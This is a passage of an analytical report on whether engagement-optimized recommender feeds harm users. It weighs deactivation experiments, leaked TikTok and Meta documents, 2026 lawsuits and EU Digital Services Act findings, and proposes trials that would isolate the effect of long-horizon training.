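The researchers combined these results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This estimate depends on the model as well as the experiment. The researchers recruited participants through Facebook advertisements and guided them through setting limits, which probably increased the tool's effect.

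The table compares these results with those of the other experiments. The wellbeing questions differed, so small differences between the effects mean little.

| Change | People | Fall in use per day | Improvement in wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook deactivated for 4 weeks, 2018 | 1,637 | – | 0.09 SD |
| Facebook deactivated for 5 extra weeks, 2020 | 17,802 | 37 minutes on Facebook | 0.060 SD |
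| Instagram deactivated for 5 extra weeks, 2020 | 13,480 | 20 minutes on Instagram | 0.041 SD |
| Payment to use less for 3 weeks, 2020 | 1,933 in the whole experiment | 56 minutes | 0.09 SD |
| Tool for setting own limits, 2020 | Same experiment | 22 minutes | 0.04 SD, not significant |
| Assigned caps of 30 minutes for 3 weeks, 2022 | 644 in three experiments | 12–29 minutes | None detected |

In the payment experiment, the gain came mainly from better concentration and less distraction. Happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety did not change significantly.

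Habit formation matters to the argument about long-horizon training because a system rewarded for future visits is rewarded for any habit it creates, even one the user would pay to break. However, the experiment combined several apps and didn't vary how any of them ranked content. A feed optimized only to keep people watching today would also build habits.

### Users who would rather the platform disappeared

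Some people keep using a platform mainly because everyone else does. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tested this in 2023 with more than 1,000 American college students (*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, 2024). They asked TikTok and Instagram users to put a price on four weeks without the app, using real money to give students a reason to answer honestly.

The students first said how much money they would want for deactivating their own account while everyone else stayed. They then answered the same question, assuming the researchers had also asked the other participating students at their college to leave. Finally, they said whether they would want to be paid, or would pay, to have all participating students' accounts deactivated, including their own. The researchers said they would carry out this mass deactivation if they could recruit two thirds of the college.

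| Who leaves for four weeks | TikTok users, on average | Instagram users, on average |
|---|---|---|
| The student alone | Want $55 | Want $47 |
| The student, after the others have been asked to leave | Want $39 | Want $37 |
| All participating students together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

About 60% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users would have paid for everyone to leave. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a later summary, reports that the most common reason they gave for staying was fear of missing out.

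The students might have disliked technology companies or wanted their classmates to spend less time on their phones. The researchers tested this by repeating the experiment with map apps, and people placed a clearly positive value on keeping those for everyone. Only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey, and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey, agreed to take part in the deactivation study. This is a more serious limitation, because people who dislike an app may be more willing to join a study about leaving it.

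These results weaken the assumption, made by Kuaishou's engineers and common in the engineering papers, that retention is a sign of satisfaction. A student can open TikTok every day and still be willing to pay for it to disappear. Better recommendations might not help that student much, because the pressure to stay comes from other people.

They also limit what the deactivation experiments can show. Felton (2026) argues that such trials usually measure what happens when one person quits while their friends stay. That person may feel left out, which would hide some of the benefit of everyone quitting together. Yet people who quit together wouldn't necessarily spend the time offline. When Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues had peers limit TikTok and Instagram together, more time went to other social apps than in earlier experiments where individuals quit alone.

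### Changing the feed while people keep the app

To test whether the ranking itself affects wellbeing, researchers need to change only the feed. The X experiment by Gauthier and colleagues did this and found no significant effect on wellbeing, but the part that switched the algorithm on probably had too few participants to detect an effect as small as that of quitting Facebook. The Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues found that ranked posts left readers angrier and more anxious, but also slightly happier, immediately after reading.

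Other experiments have measured time instead of mood. *Toxic content and user engagement on social media* (2025) describes a browser extension that hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. The 742 users didn't know which content was missing, and those whose toxic content was hidden spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements. A separate survey experiment suggested that toxicity makes people curious, and that what they engage with isn't necessarily good for them.

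A feed trained to maximise time spent would therefore be rewarded for keeping some toxic posts, whatever its time horizon. By the Google engineers' argument, toxic posts, like clickbait, might eventually drive people away, so hiding them should eventually increase use. Any such benefit was too small or too slow to outweigh the loss of use within six weeks.

A recommender can also lengthen sessions without sophisticated training. In *WatchLens* (2026), a small case study, people used an experimental video site that chose its next suggestion by different rules. They watched for longer per session when the site suggested videos similar to the current one. The study measured viewing and what people did next, so the longer sessions could reflect either enjoyment or difficulty stopping.

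There are few of these experiments partly because outsiders can hide a platform's recommendations but can rarely reproduce them. *SwitchTube* (2026) is an app that lets people watch YouTube with recommendations off by default. It also has a mode full of recommendations, but because YouTube restricts its data, these are generally popular videos instead of personalised ones. An extension from MIT CSAIL, a computer science laboratory, avoids this problem by replacing some of YouTube's suggestions with generic ones, but it records what people click rather than how they feel.

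Sample size is another obstacle. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) followed 664 desktop users for six weeks while an extension hid toxic posts from a random group. With two equal groups, an experiment of that size can reliably detect effects as small as about 0.2 SD, or somewhat smaller if it adjusts for people's earlier mood. Detecting an effect of 0.06 SD, the size of the effect from quitting Facebook, would require roughly 8,700 people. Changing part of a feed is likely to have a smaller effect than removing the whole platform, so detecting it would probably require even more people.

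### Satisfaction, notifications and return visits

If people come back more often to a service that treats them well, training for retention could improve their experience. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of platform experts that supports this idea, but outsiders can't examine the companies' internal tests.

Facebook's Horizon system, which loses reward for each notification it sends, may be another example. Its engineers reported a rise in activity, which fits the idea that interrupting people less can lead them to use a service more later, although it doesn't show that people felt less pestered. The experiment on recommendations based on people's ideals gives more direct support, because the people who received them were more inclined to use the service again.

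Time on a platform can be a poor guide to how pleasant people find it. In *Social media advertising loads as prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) used an extension to hide 82% of the advertisements people saw on Facebook, and time on the platform rose by only 6%. If removing most ads changes use that little, an operator that tracks only time spent could miss quite large improvements or annoyances.

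### Large effects behind a small average

An average effect of 0.06 SD could mean that leaving Facebook helps everyone slightly. It could also mean that leaving helps 5% of users by 1.2 SD, a very large effect, and does nothing for the other 95% (0.05 × 1.2 = 0.06). Or leaving could help 10% by 1 SD and make the rest slightly worse off. Very different policies would make sense in each case.

Even a small effect spread evenly can matter for the people who are worst off. If wellbeing scores follow a bell curve and everyone improves by 0.06 SD, the share of people below the original cutoff for the unhappiest 5% falls to about 4.4%. On a platform with a hundred million users, about 600,000 fewer people would be below that cutoff.

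The experiments give some evidence that effects differ by age and sex. Leaving Instagram improved the emotional state of women aged 18 to 24 by 0.111 SD, while the estimates for younger men and for older people of both sexes were less than half as large and not significant. Allcott and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and the difference between the four groups narrowly missed significance (p = 0.062). Leaving Facebook helped people aged 35 and over more than younger people, so the Instagram pattern doesn't hold for all social media.

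Self-control problems also vary widely. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimate that they add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of people and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

It is less clear whether people who are already unhappy are more vulnerable. In the 2018 Facebook experiment, people whose wellbeing was lower at the start gained more from leaving, but the larger 2020 experiments found no significant difference. Psychiatric News' *Reduced Social Media Use Improves Well-Being in High-Risk Young Adults* (2026) reports on a population study in which heavy users with symptoms of depression or anxiety seemed to benefit from using their phones less. That study wasn't randomised, and when Allcott and colleagues applied common non-experimental methods to their own data, the results differed unpredictably from the experimental ones and were sometimes in the opposite direction.

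The people most at risk may also be missing from these experiments. Fewer than 1% of those invited to the 2020 deactivation experiments took part, and people who can't bear to be without Instagram probably wouldn't accept $25 a week to stop using it. All the participants were adults, although much of the public concern is about teenagers.

To find a vulnerable minority, researchers would need to name the likely groups in advance and recruit enough people from each. They could also compare the full distribution of scores, in addition to the averages. If a feed badly hurts a few people and doesn't affect the rest, its users should have more very low scores than the comparison group. This wouldn't identify who was hurt. To find out, researchers could switch the same people between two feeds several times and see whose mood repeatedly changes with the feed, although this would miss harm that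 builds up slowly or persists after the switch.

Platforms are in the best position to run experiments on wellbeing. They already keep holdout groups, and could survey them regularly about mood and sleep and link the answers to what each person saw. They could also sample from all their users, including people who would never answer a research advertisement, and keep participants on different rankings for months. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song call for independent researchers to get access to such data under privacy protections.

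## Company documents, lawsuits and regulators' findings

Platforms have measured far more about their users than they publish, and leaks, lawsuits and regulators' investigations have revealed some of those measurements. They cover things outsiders can't test, such as the effects of changing the ranking for millions of people. But the public sees only excerpts, usually chosen by someone who is suing the company or defending it.

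### Leaks, allegations and verdicts as evidence

Internal documents are most useful when they are published in full, because readers can then check how staff collected the data and how many people they asked. An A/B test in such a document may be evidence of an effect, but a memo in the same file in which an engineer worries about angry posts is evidence only that the engineer was worried. If only journalists have seen a document, readers depend on what those journalists chose to report, and details often change as other outlets retell the story.

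An allegation in a lawsuit is one side's account. The plaintiff's lawyers quote the most damaging sentences from thousands of pages of documents, and the company may not answer for months. An allegation is better supported if the company concedes part of it in its filings.

A preliminary finding under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, is stronger evidence because the European Commission can demand internal data before issuing it. But the Commission issues the finding before the company has responded to the evidence, and it both investigates and decides the case.

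Both sides present evidence at a trial, but the verdict decides only the legal question before the court, and a settlement leaves that question undecided. In American civil cases, the side bringing the claim usually has to show only that it is more likely true than not. A jury can decide that a company misled the public about a risk without measuring the size of the risk.

### The change TikTok withheld from 15 million users

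In 2021, TikTok changed its algorithm to stop it from flooding people with videos on the same harmful themes. It kept 10% of its American users, about 15 million people, on the old version for up to a year. According to a confidential company document that Bloomberg described in August 2026, TikTok wanted to know whether the safer feed reduced "stickiness", roughly how well the app keeps people using it. *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's account of the document, which was under a court seal.

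TikTok compiled the 14-page document in March 2023, after Bloomberg Businessweek asked about the safety of teenagers. The reviewers examined the account of a 16-year-old New Yorker who had been in the group without the change and who died by suicide in February 2022. In his last two weeks he saw 7,563 videos, about 540 a day. The reviewers judged that 73% had themes such as sadness or mental-health struggles but broke no rules, and that almost 10% broke them. They noted that TikTok's protections against filter bubbles had not applied to his account "by design".

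If press accounts are accurate, TikTok staff found that its ranking had given a real teenager a feed in which about five in six videos were troubling or against the rules. Campaign groups had reported similar feeds from test accounts, but a script determined what those accounts watched.

One case can't show that the feed caused the death. The boy may have watched sad videos because he was already unhappy. TikTok reviewed his account because he had died, and in any group of 15 million people, some will die within a year whatever their feeds contain. The case also can't show that the withheld change would have protected him. That change may have worked poorly, as the Commission now believes TikTok's current measures to vary its feed do.

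TikTok could have investigated both questions for the group as a whole. New York's lawyers allege that the company chose the users at random. If so, the change would account for any difference between them and everyone else. TikTok could have compared how often the two groups saw runs of videos on the same theme, and then asked people in both how they felt. By the calculation used earlier for wellbeing experiments, surveying about 8,700 people would be enough to detect an effect as small as that of leaving Facebook. Half of them would come from the group without the change, which is about three in every 10,000 of its members. Press accounts of the test mention no such survey.

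They also omit what TikTok found about stickiness, which the test was meant to measure. If use fell under the safer feed, repetitive, gloomy videos were holding people's attention, and a system trained on engagement would have been rewarded for showing them. If use stayed the same, TikTok could have protected everyone without reducing use.

TikTok had already given the change to 90% of its American users, so it evidently launched it without waiting for the result. Companies routinely keep a holdout group after launching a change to measure its effect. Critics object that this holdout group went without a safety measure and included minors.

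Secondhand accounts are unclear on this point. In August, Stanciuc first described a group that stayed on the old version, then two weeks later described an experiment that "switched off" a safety feature. Reddick (2026), in *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users*, puts the group at 10% of the platform's users, without limiting it to the United States. Readers can't resolve these differences until they can see the document.

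The case reveals little about how TikTok trains its recommender, but it does show that the company judged a change to its feed partly by its effect on continued use. Judging changes this way is one way a platform can pursue retention without RL, although TikTok launched this change even though it suspected that use might fall.

### The senators' letter and New York's complaint

On 19 August 2026, Senators Marsha Blackburn (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) wrote to TikTok about the test. According to Stanciuc's *Two senators give TikTok until 1 September to explain its safety test* (2026), they asked 13 questions, including who had known about the test, when executives found out and why TikTok had allowed minors into the group. They also asked for the full document and a list of every American experiment in which TikTok had withheld, disabled, delayed or weakened a safety feature,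 with the number of users and minors in each.

That list would be valuable to researchers because each entry would be a randomised test of a change TikTok thought might protect people. However, the letter includes a request for the number of people affected, not for the results.

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued TikTok in 2024. She filed an expanded complaint at the end of August 2026, and a judge ordered the new claims unsealed that October. *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (Carville and Mekelburg, 2026) reports that she attributes the claims about the withheld change to Bloomberg's article, so the complaint shouldn't count as independent confirmation of Bloomberg's reporting.

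In a court filing responding to this account, TikTok accepted that some users in its tests may continue to receive "the original experience", but denied that this made the platform less safe for them. It also said that, like most companies, it regularly tests new features to see how they work in practice.

The complaint also describes a second set of tests, which Reuters covers in *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Novak Jones, 2026). The tests involved "Algo Refresh", a TikTok tool that lets people reset their recommendations. New York alleges that in 2023 the company repeatedly gave thousands of users, including teenagers and children, a version that did nothing, though they believed it had reset their feeds. TikTok compared time on the app and advertising revenue between these users and people who got the working tool. A product manager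 for digital wellbeing allegedly objected that a placebo group "completely conflicts with" a feature meant to give users control.

The experiment's design is strong because a placebo group separates the effect of new recommendations from the effect of expecting them. People who press a reset button may use the app differently simply because they expect a new feed. The results could show how much a change in the feed alone affects use among people unhappy enough with their recommendations to want new ones. Novak Jones reports no results, and the outcomes New York lists are commercial, so even the full data might not show whether the reset made anyone feel better.

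New York also alleges that the working version changed recommendations only temporarily, although TikTok told users it would reset the algorithm. In their audit of TikTok, Kaplan and colleagues found a similar pattern with other controls, with feeds often filling with a topic again once an account resumed watching it. TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations, and the case is pending.

### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

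The best-known leak from Meta concerns which posts Facebook's ranking promoted. In January 2018, the company changed its News Feed to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions", such as comments and reshares among friends, and said this would be better for people's wellbeing. In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former product manager, leaked thousands of pages of internal documents, which The Wall Street Journal used for a series of articles.

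According to the Journal, Facebook's data scientists found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, which the new formula favoured. Political parties in Europe told the company that they had started posting more attacks because attacks now spread further. One party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative.

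The estimate came from a party's staff and was passed on in a Facebook memo, which a newspaper then reported, so the exact figure deserves little trust. But it is a rare account by people in politics of the process Clementson proposes, in which ranking changes what people choose to post.

Staff proposed several remedies. Part of the formula favoured posts that a model predicted would be reshared in long chains, and in 2020 Facebook removed that advantage for posts about politics and health. According to an internal memo, the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, didn't want to go further if doing so would materially reduce meaningful social interactions. The cut to the reshare weight that Narayanan describes also came in 2020.

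The formula went beyond the immediate click by predicting whether other people would pass a post on, but it did not predict how a user would behave weeks later. The reported documents describe a weighted sum of predictions, not RL. They are therefore evidence that engagement ranking can reward hostile posts and that executives weighed fixes against an engagement target, but they do not show that long-horizon training played a part.

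### Meta's research on teenagers and on quitting Facebook

Haugen's documents also included research on Instagram. According to a 2019 slide, the app made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook responded by publishing two of the slide presentations with its own notes, so outsiders can check what the figure means. It came from asking girls who said they already had body image problems whether Instagram made those problems better or worse. For the other 11 problems the company asked about, teenage girls who had the problem were more likely to say Instagram helped than hurt.

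Many girls evidently blamed Instagram for making them feel worse about their bodies, which any company should take seriously. But people can misjudge what causes their moods, and Facebook had no comparison group. The questions also covered Instagram as a whole, including photos from friends and celebrities the girls had chosen to follow.

Reuters reported in October 2025 that Meta's researchers had surveyed 1,149 teenagers for an internal study during the 2023–24 school year and examined what Instagram showed them over three months. Among the 223 who often felt bad about their bodies after using the app, 10.5% of the content was what Meta called "eating disorder adjacent", such as posts that judged body types, compared with 3.3% among the others.

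This is closer to the evidence a judge would want, because the data on feelings and feeds came from the same teenagers. But Meta's researchers wrote that they couldn't establish which caused which. The content may have made the teenagers feel worse, or those who already disliked their bodies may have lingered on such posts and so received more of them. Both could be true, in which case the recommender would be worsening an existing problem, even if nobody intended to create one.

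Reuters reported in November 2025 that American school districts suing Meta accuse it of abandoning research because it disliked the results. According to their court filings, people who stopped using Facebook for a week in a 2020 project called Mercury reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The districts allege that Meta blamed these results on negative media coverage of the company, while some of its researchers privately defended the findings. Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed.

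Meta's objection has some merit. Participants in such a study know that they have quit Facebook, and those who have read that it makes people unhappy may report feeling better because they expect to. The published deactivation studies have the same weakness, including the large one from 2020 on which Meta's staff collaborated. That study found a small improvement in emotional state, so the reported direction of the Mercury results is plausible. The allegation is more important as evidence about the company's candour than as a new estimate of harm. Because participants quit Facebook entirely, the study also can't isolate the effect of the feed's ranking.

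### The 2026 cases in American courts

New Mexico's case against Meta has gone furthest. A jury awarded $375 million after finding that the company had hidden the full extent of the mental-health harm its apps caused, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*. In August 2026, a judge ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million for treatment and prevention. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026) reports his ruling that Meta had helped fuel the state's youth mental health crisis. Meta said it would appeal.

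New Mexico had also asked for changes to Meta's recommendation systems. The judge declined to order them, according to a local news report, The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026). He was concerned that such an order might conflict with the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and with Section 230, which shields platforms from liability for what their users post. He did require Meta to keep improving how it identifies underage users.

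His finding that the platforms contributed to the crisis covers everything on them, including messages, strangers' contact with children and posts by friends. It therefore doesn't establish whether a different ranking would have reduced the harm.

A federal trial in Oakland, California, might have revealed more if Meta had not settled. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, states had accused Meta of deliberately designing features that addict children and concealing this from the public. The trial began in mid-August and ended within about a week, without testimony from Zuckerberg. The day before it ended, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that he had not hidden information about the app's safety.

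Under the settlement, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over ten years without admitting wrongdoing, according to ABC News' *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026). Users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift, and will no longer see like counts. Meta will also stop sending notifications to children during school hours. Carville and Mekelburg add that $5.3 billion of the payment depends on whether TikTok and Snap accept similar changes and make comparable contributions.

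The settlement also lets young users choose a feed that isn't personalised. Meta could produce useful evidence by measuring the effects, but users who choose this feed will differ from those who don't, just as people who had chosen X's chronological feed differed from those who kept the default. Meta would learn much more by offering the feed first to a random half of its young users and asking both halves how they felt.

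| Case | Outcome reported by October 2026 | Bearing on ranking |
|---|---|---|
| New Mexico against Meta | $375 million verdict and $567 million order; Meta plans to appeal | Judge reportedly declined to order algorithm changes |
| Nearly all other states against Meta | Settlement of up to $18 billion, subject to court approval | Optional non-personalised feed for young users |
| Alabama against TikTok | Settlement of up to $300 million | Changes to how the app works for teenagers in the state |
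| New York against TikTok | Pending | Allegations about the withheld change and placebo resets |

The sums depend on the law, the number of young users and how much each company wanted to avoid a trial, so they aren't a measure of harm.

### Risk assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the serious risks they create, including risks to mental wellbeing, and to consider how the design of their recommenders influences those risks. They must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps to reduce those risks.

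In its 2025 assessment, TikTok calls rabbit holes "Concentrated Content". Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, writes that TikTok acknowledges much of what its critics say. The company accepts that recommendations based on past engagement may narrow what people see, that repetition may harm wellbeing even when each video follows the rules, and that recommenders may contribute to extended use.

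The assessment is much weaker on measurement. TikTok gives one set of ratings to a broad category that also covers extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges. It rates these risks as medium-high in severity and "likely" to occur, and the overall risk as medium-high before its safety measures and medium after them. Isola notes that the assessment provides little information on how often people receive similar videos after watching one, whether the videos become more extreme, or whether runs of similar videos keep people on the app longer.

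TikTok's main remedy is a set of "dispersion" models, which are meant to break up runs of similar videos that are acceptable individually but may become a problem in large numbers. TikTok doesn't disclose how much repetition the models allow. To support its lower rating, TikTok cites removals of videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But the dispersion models apply to videos that don't break the rules, so the number of removals doesn't show whether they work. Isola finds that TikTok measures how many people use the tools for adjusting their own feeds, rather than what the tools change.

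The change that TikTok withheld from some users in 2021 had a similar purpose to dispersion, and that holdout group could have provided the evidence that Isola finds missing. TikTok only needed to compare how often users with and without the protection received several similar videos in a row.

The DSA also makes each of these platforms pay for a yearly audit by an independent organisation. The first reports came out in late 2024. Auditors check whether the platform has met each of its duties under the law and give a positive, qualified or negative opinion. For recommenders, these duties include explaining the main factors that determine what users see and offering at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling them. Auditors also check whether the platform considered its recommender in its risk assessment.

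These audits therefore differ from the experiments and sock-puppet studies. An auditor can confirm that TikTok describes its ranking factors and that the non-personalised option works without finding out whether the personalised feed makes users sadder. The law doesn't require the auditor to compare users under different rankings, let alone under different discount factors. A positive opinion is evidence of compliance, but it doesn't show that the feed is harmless to preferences, polarization or wellbeing.

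### Three preliminary findings against TikTok

The European Commission's first finding of 2026, on 6 February, concerned addictive design. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the personalised recommender among the features at issue. The Commission drew on TikTok's internal data, published research and interviews with experts, including specialists in behavioural addiction. It concluded that TikTok had not properly assessed how these features could harm users, and that people could too easily dismiss its tools for limiting screen time.

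The Commission also objected that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. Kuaishou's engineers counted more frequent opening as a success when they tested their retention system. Frequent opening can be evidence of either satisfaction or compulsion, so researchers also need to ask users how they feel.

TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and said it would challenge them by every available means, according to *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

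The findings that the European Commission sent on 24 July (IDPC, *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act*, 2026) are less relevant here because they concern who sees teenagers' posts, rather than how the feed affects teenagers who watch it. When minors make their accounts public, TikTok can recommend posts by 16- and 17-year-olds to any other user, and the Commission thinks it should stop doing so.

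On 6 November, the European Commission argued in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* that the more people interact with a type of content, the more of it TikTok recommends, and that this "rabbit hole" effect can harm mental health when the content is about sadness, isolation or body image. It found both TikTok's risk assessment and its remedies inadequate.

EU officials told reporters that they had obtained internal documents and studied about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and system-design specialists. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that the officials deliberately focused on videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. They argued that such videos may look harmless individually but do damage when users see hundreds or thousands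 of them.

They also found that TikTok's dispersion methods were ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. New York similarly alleged that the effect of a reset was only temporary. The finding about the button agrees less well with Kaplan and colleagues, who reduced a topic's share of the feed by marking videos "Not Interested". But they didn't test sadness or body image, and the Washington Post's estimates suggest that mental-health videos are harder to clear from a feed than some other subjects.

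The Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't learn to evade them. Outsiders therefore don't know how its accounts behaved, how many real users' feeds it examined or what it used for comparison. The number of videos alone isn't much help in judging the findings. The teenager in TikTok's internal review would have seen 20,000 videos in about 37 days. Pecher's much smaller team recorded over 80,000 in an audit that mostly found no lasting concentration outside US politics.

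These results are compatible if rabbit holes are uncommon but severe. Masood and colleagues found that the average donor's viewing didn't narrow over 160 days, but a small group whose feeds fill with distressing videos could easily go unnoticed in an average over 100 people. The Commission's case doesn't depend on how common such feeds are, because the DSA requires platforms to address risks to vulnerable users.

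According to Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), which quotes the Commission's press release at length, the Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly say they want, stop using viewing time as an indicator for recommendations, make its controls easier to find, and test the algorithm regularly.

The proposal on viewing time would change which behaviour counts as a sign of interest, whether a recommender is trained for immediate or longer-term results. A system that predicts only how long someone will watch the next video would have to change, but one trained to bring people back the next day could continue if it relied on other signals. An official said that the investigators "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". Their evidence may be enough to judge whether TikTok met its duties,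 but it leaves open how the company trains its recommender.

A TikTok spokesperson called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they distorted the platform's architecture and its commitment to safety. The company can examine the evidence and reply in writing. The Commission will consult the European Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators, before it decides. If the Commission confirms the findings, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover.

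The Commission's proposed KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026, would extend the principle beyond TikTok by barring platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children. Officials told Martin that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this provision.

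## Separating the effect of long-horizon training from other causes

Even if the European Commission is right that TikTok gives some vulnerable users long runs of videos about sadness, this wouldn't show long-horizon training was the cause, because a system that optimizes only for the next video could produce the same feed. The right remedy depends on the cause, since banning rewards for return visits would do little for these users if autoplay or the way TikTok predicts viewing time were responsible.

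### Other ways to get the same feed

A myopic ranker, which accounts only for the next video, can still fill a feed with similar videos. Suppose a teenager watches a sad video to the end. The ranker then predicts a long viewing time for similar videos and shows another. If the teenager watches that too, the prediction rises further. After fifty rounds, the feed may be full of sad videos.

A feed also depends on what content is available and how the platform's owner chooses to handle it. On Kuaishou, many creators are "viral content farms", which mostly post clips recycled from other videos. The *OneRec Technical Report* describes how these videos took up a significantly larger share of recommendations under the new system unless engineers filtered them out. The engineers then lowered the reward for such videos whenever their share of recommendations exceeded a set limit. Exposure to them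 fell by 9.59%, while watch time and time in the app held steady. A critic who saw only the first feed might have blamed RL for a problem that the engineers reduced by changing the reward, without abandoning RL.

Autoplay and endless scrolling keep videos playing or appearing regardless of how they are ranked. Users' own tastes also affect what they watch. In the YouTube study with counterfactual bots, heavy viewers of partisan videos chose more of them than the recommendations alone would have supplied.

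An outsider also cannot infer the goal of a feed's training from the feed itself. When Stray and colleagues replaced the platforms' rankings with calmer alternatives, active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook but rose by 0.32 minutes a day on X. A calmer feed would not be expected to increase time on X if the platform's ranking already maximised it.

### What a chronological comparison mixes together

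Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one rules out some of these explanations, since both groups use the same app and start with similar tastes, but the feeds still differ in many ways. In the X experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, the ranked feed reordered posts from accounts people followed and added posts from accounts they didn't. Its posts averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Differences between the groups could therefore also come from seeing more popular posts or posts from unfollowed accounts.

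The platforms' own comparisons also mix several causes. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on the workshop of platform experts that Milli and colleagues cited. Several platforms keep some users on a "chronological" feed for months or years, but this feed usually retains some quality filters and rules for variety. The ranked feed's formula includes many terms besides predicted engagement.

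If a platform does use long-horizon training, the effect of its ranked feed has at least two parts:

ranked − chronological = (myopic − chronological) + (long-horizon − myopic)

If the experiment finds that the ranked feed shifts some attitude by 0.12 SD, that total doesn't show whether the longer horizon increased or reduced the shift. Myopic ranking might account for 0.10 SD and the longer horizon for the other 0.02. Or myopic ranking might cause a shift of 0.15 SD, which the longer horizon reduces by 0.03, as the Google engineers' argument about clickbait would suggest.

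### A trial that changes only the horizon

To measure the last term, a platform would randomly assign users to two versions of its recommender. Both would have the same interface, catalogue, moderation rules and notifications, and would train the same kind of model on the same reward, such as minutes watched. One version would use a discount factor γ of 0, and the other would use a γ high enough, and steps long enough, for the next month or two to count. The two groups would still see different items, because the horizon could affect users through the items they are shown.

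The effects of long-horizon training can easily leak into the myopic version. Staff should choose its settings without looking at retention, or it would be indirectly optimized for retention. Each version should also be trained only on data from its own users. Otherwise the myopic model would learn from habits that the long-horizon model had created.

A platform could also test each of the two horizons with two rewards, such as minutes watched and users' ratings of their time, giving four groups to compare. If the longer horizon caused harm only when the reward was minutes watched, changing the reward might be a better remedy than shortening the horizon.

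Participants would choose from a neutral menu of items and answer questions about their political attitudes and wellbeing before the trial and again after one, three and six months. Then everyone would get the same feed for several weeks and repeat both tasks a final time.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Groups differ during the trial but not after the return to a common feed | The content affected people while they were seeing it |
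| Groups still choose differently from the neutral menu after the return | The longer horizon caused a preference shift |
| Both groups change by the same amount | Outside events, or something the two versions share |
| Neither group changes | No effect large enough for the trial to detect |

The common feed needs to be designed carefully, because a temporary change in ranking can affect how much people use a platform even after the change ends. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a sleep-reminder campaign on a large short-video platform. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking scores of short videos in which celebrities encouraged people to rest. Among users randomly assigned to the campaign, late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%. Use remained higher for several weeks after the campaign ended.

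Luo and colleagues attribute this mainly to the recommender, which had been showing some people too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. The campaign produced new data on their tastes, and the system kept recommending related videos. Ordinary retraining could have this effect without planning ahead. A difference that outlasts a trial may therefore come from the system's records rather than a change in the person. To separate these causes, the common feed would have to ignore everything recorded during the trial, including the accounts people had started to follow.

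Outsiders could attempt a rough version with a browser extension like the one Stray and colleagues used. That extension worked on the top 30 to 50 items each platform supplied, so the platform's own system would still choose most of the material. Outsiders would also have to train a long-horizon ranker on far less data than a platform has.

### The closest published experiments

No published experiment appears to have both compared training horizons on live users and measured those users' attitudes. Companies have made the comparison, and researchers have separately measured attitudes under different rankings.

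Spotify came closest to changing only the horizon. Maystre and colleagues tested a banner on the app's home screen that recommended one podcast the user had never tried. For the control group, the system picked the podcast with the highest predicted chance of a listen. For the main treatment group, it used the same prediction but multiplied it by an estimate of what would follow:

score = chance of listening × (1 + expected days of listening over the next two months)

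Suppose a user has a 10% chance of trying podcast A and would return to it on two days, and a 6% chance of trying podcast B and would return to it on nine days. The control system picks A. Counting the first day, the long-term scores are 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 for A and 0.06 × 10 = 0.6 for B, so the treatment system picks B.

The recommendations ran for a week in twelve markets, and the engineers followed listening for 60 days. For about 37% of users, every version of the system chose the same podcast. Among the rest, the long-term version led fewer people to try the recommended show but increased the minutes they spent on it by 81% and the number of days they listened by 32%. A longer horizon can therefore greatly change what people see and do, even when everything else stays nearly the same. But these figures cover only one recommendation and one show, and they don't measure changes in taste.

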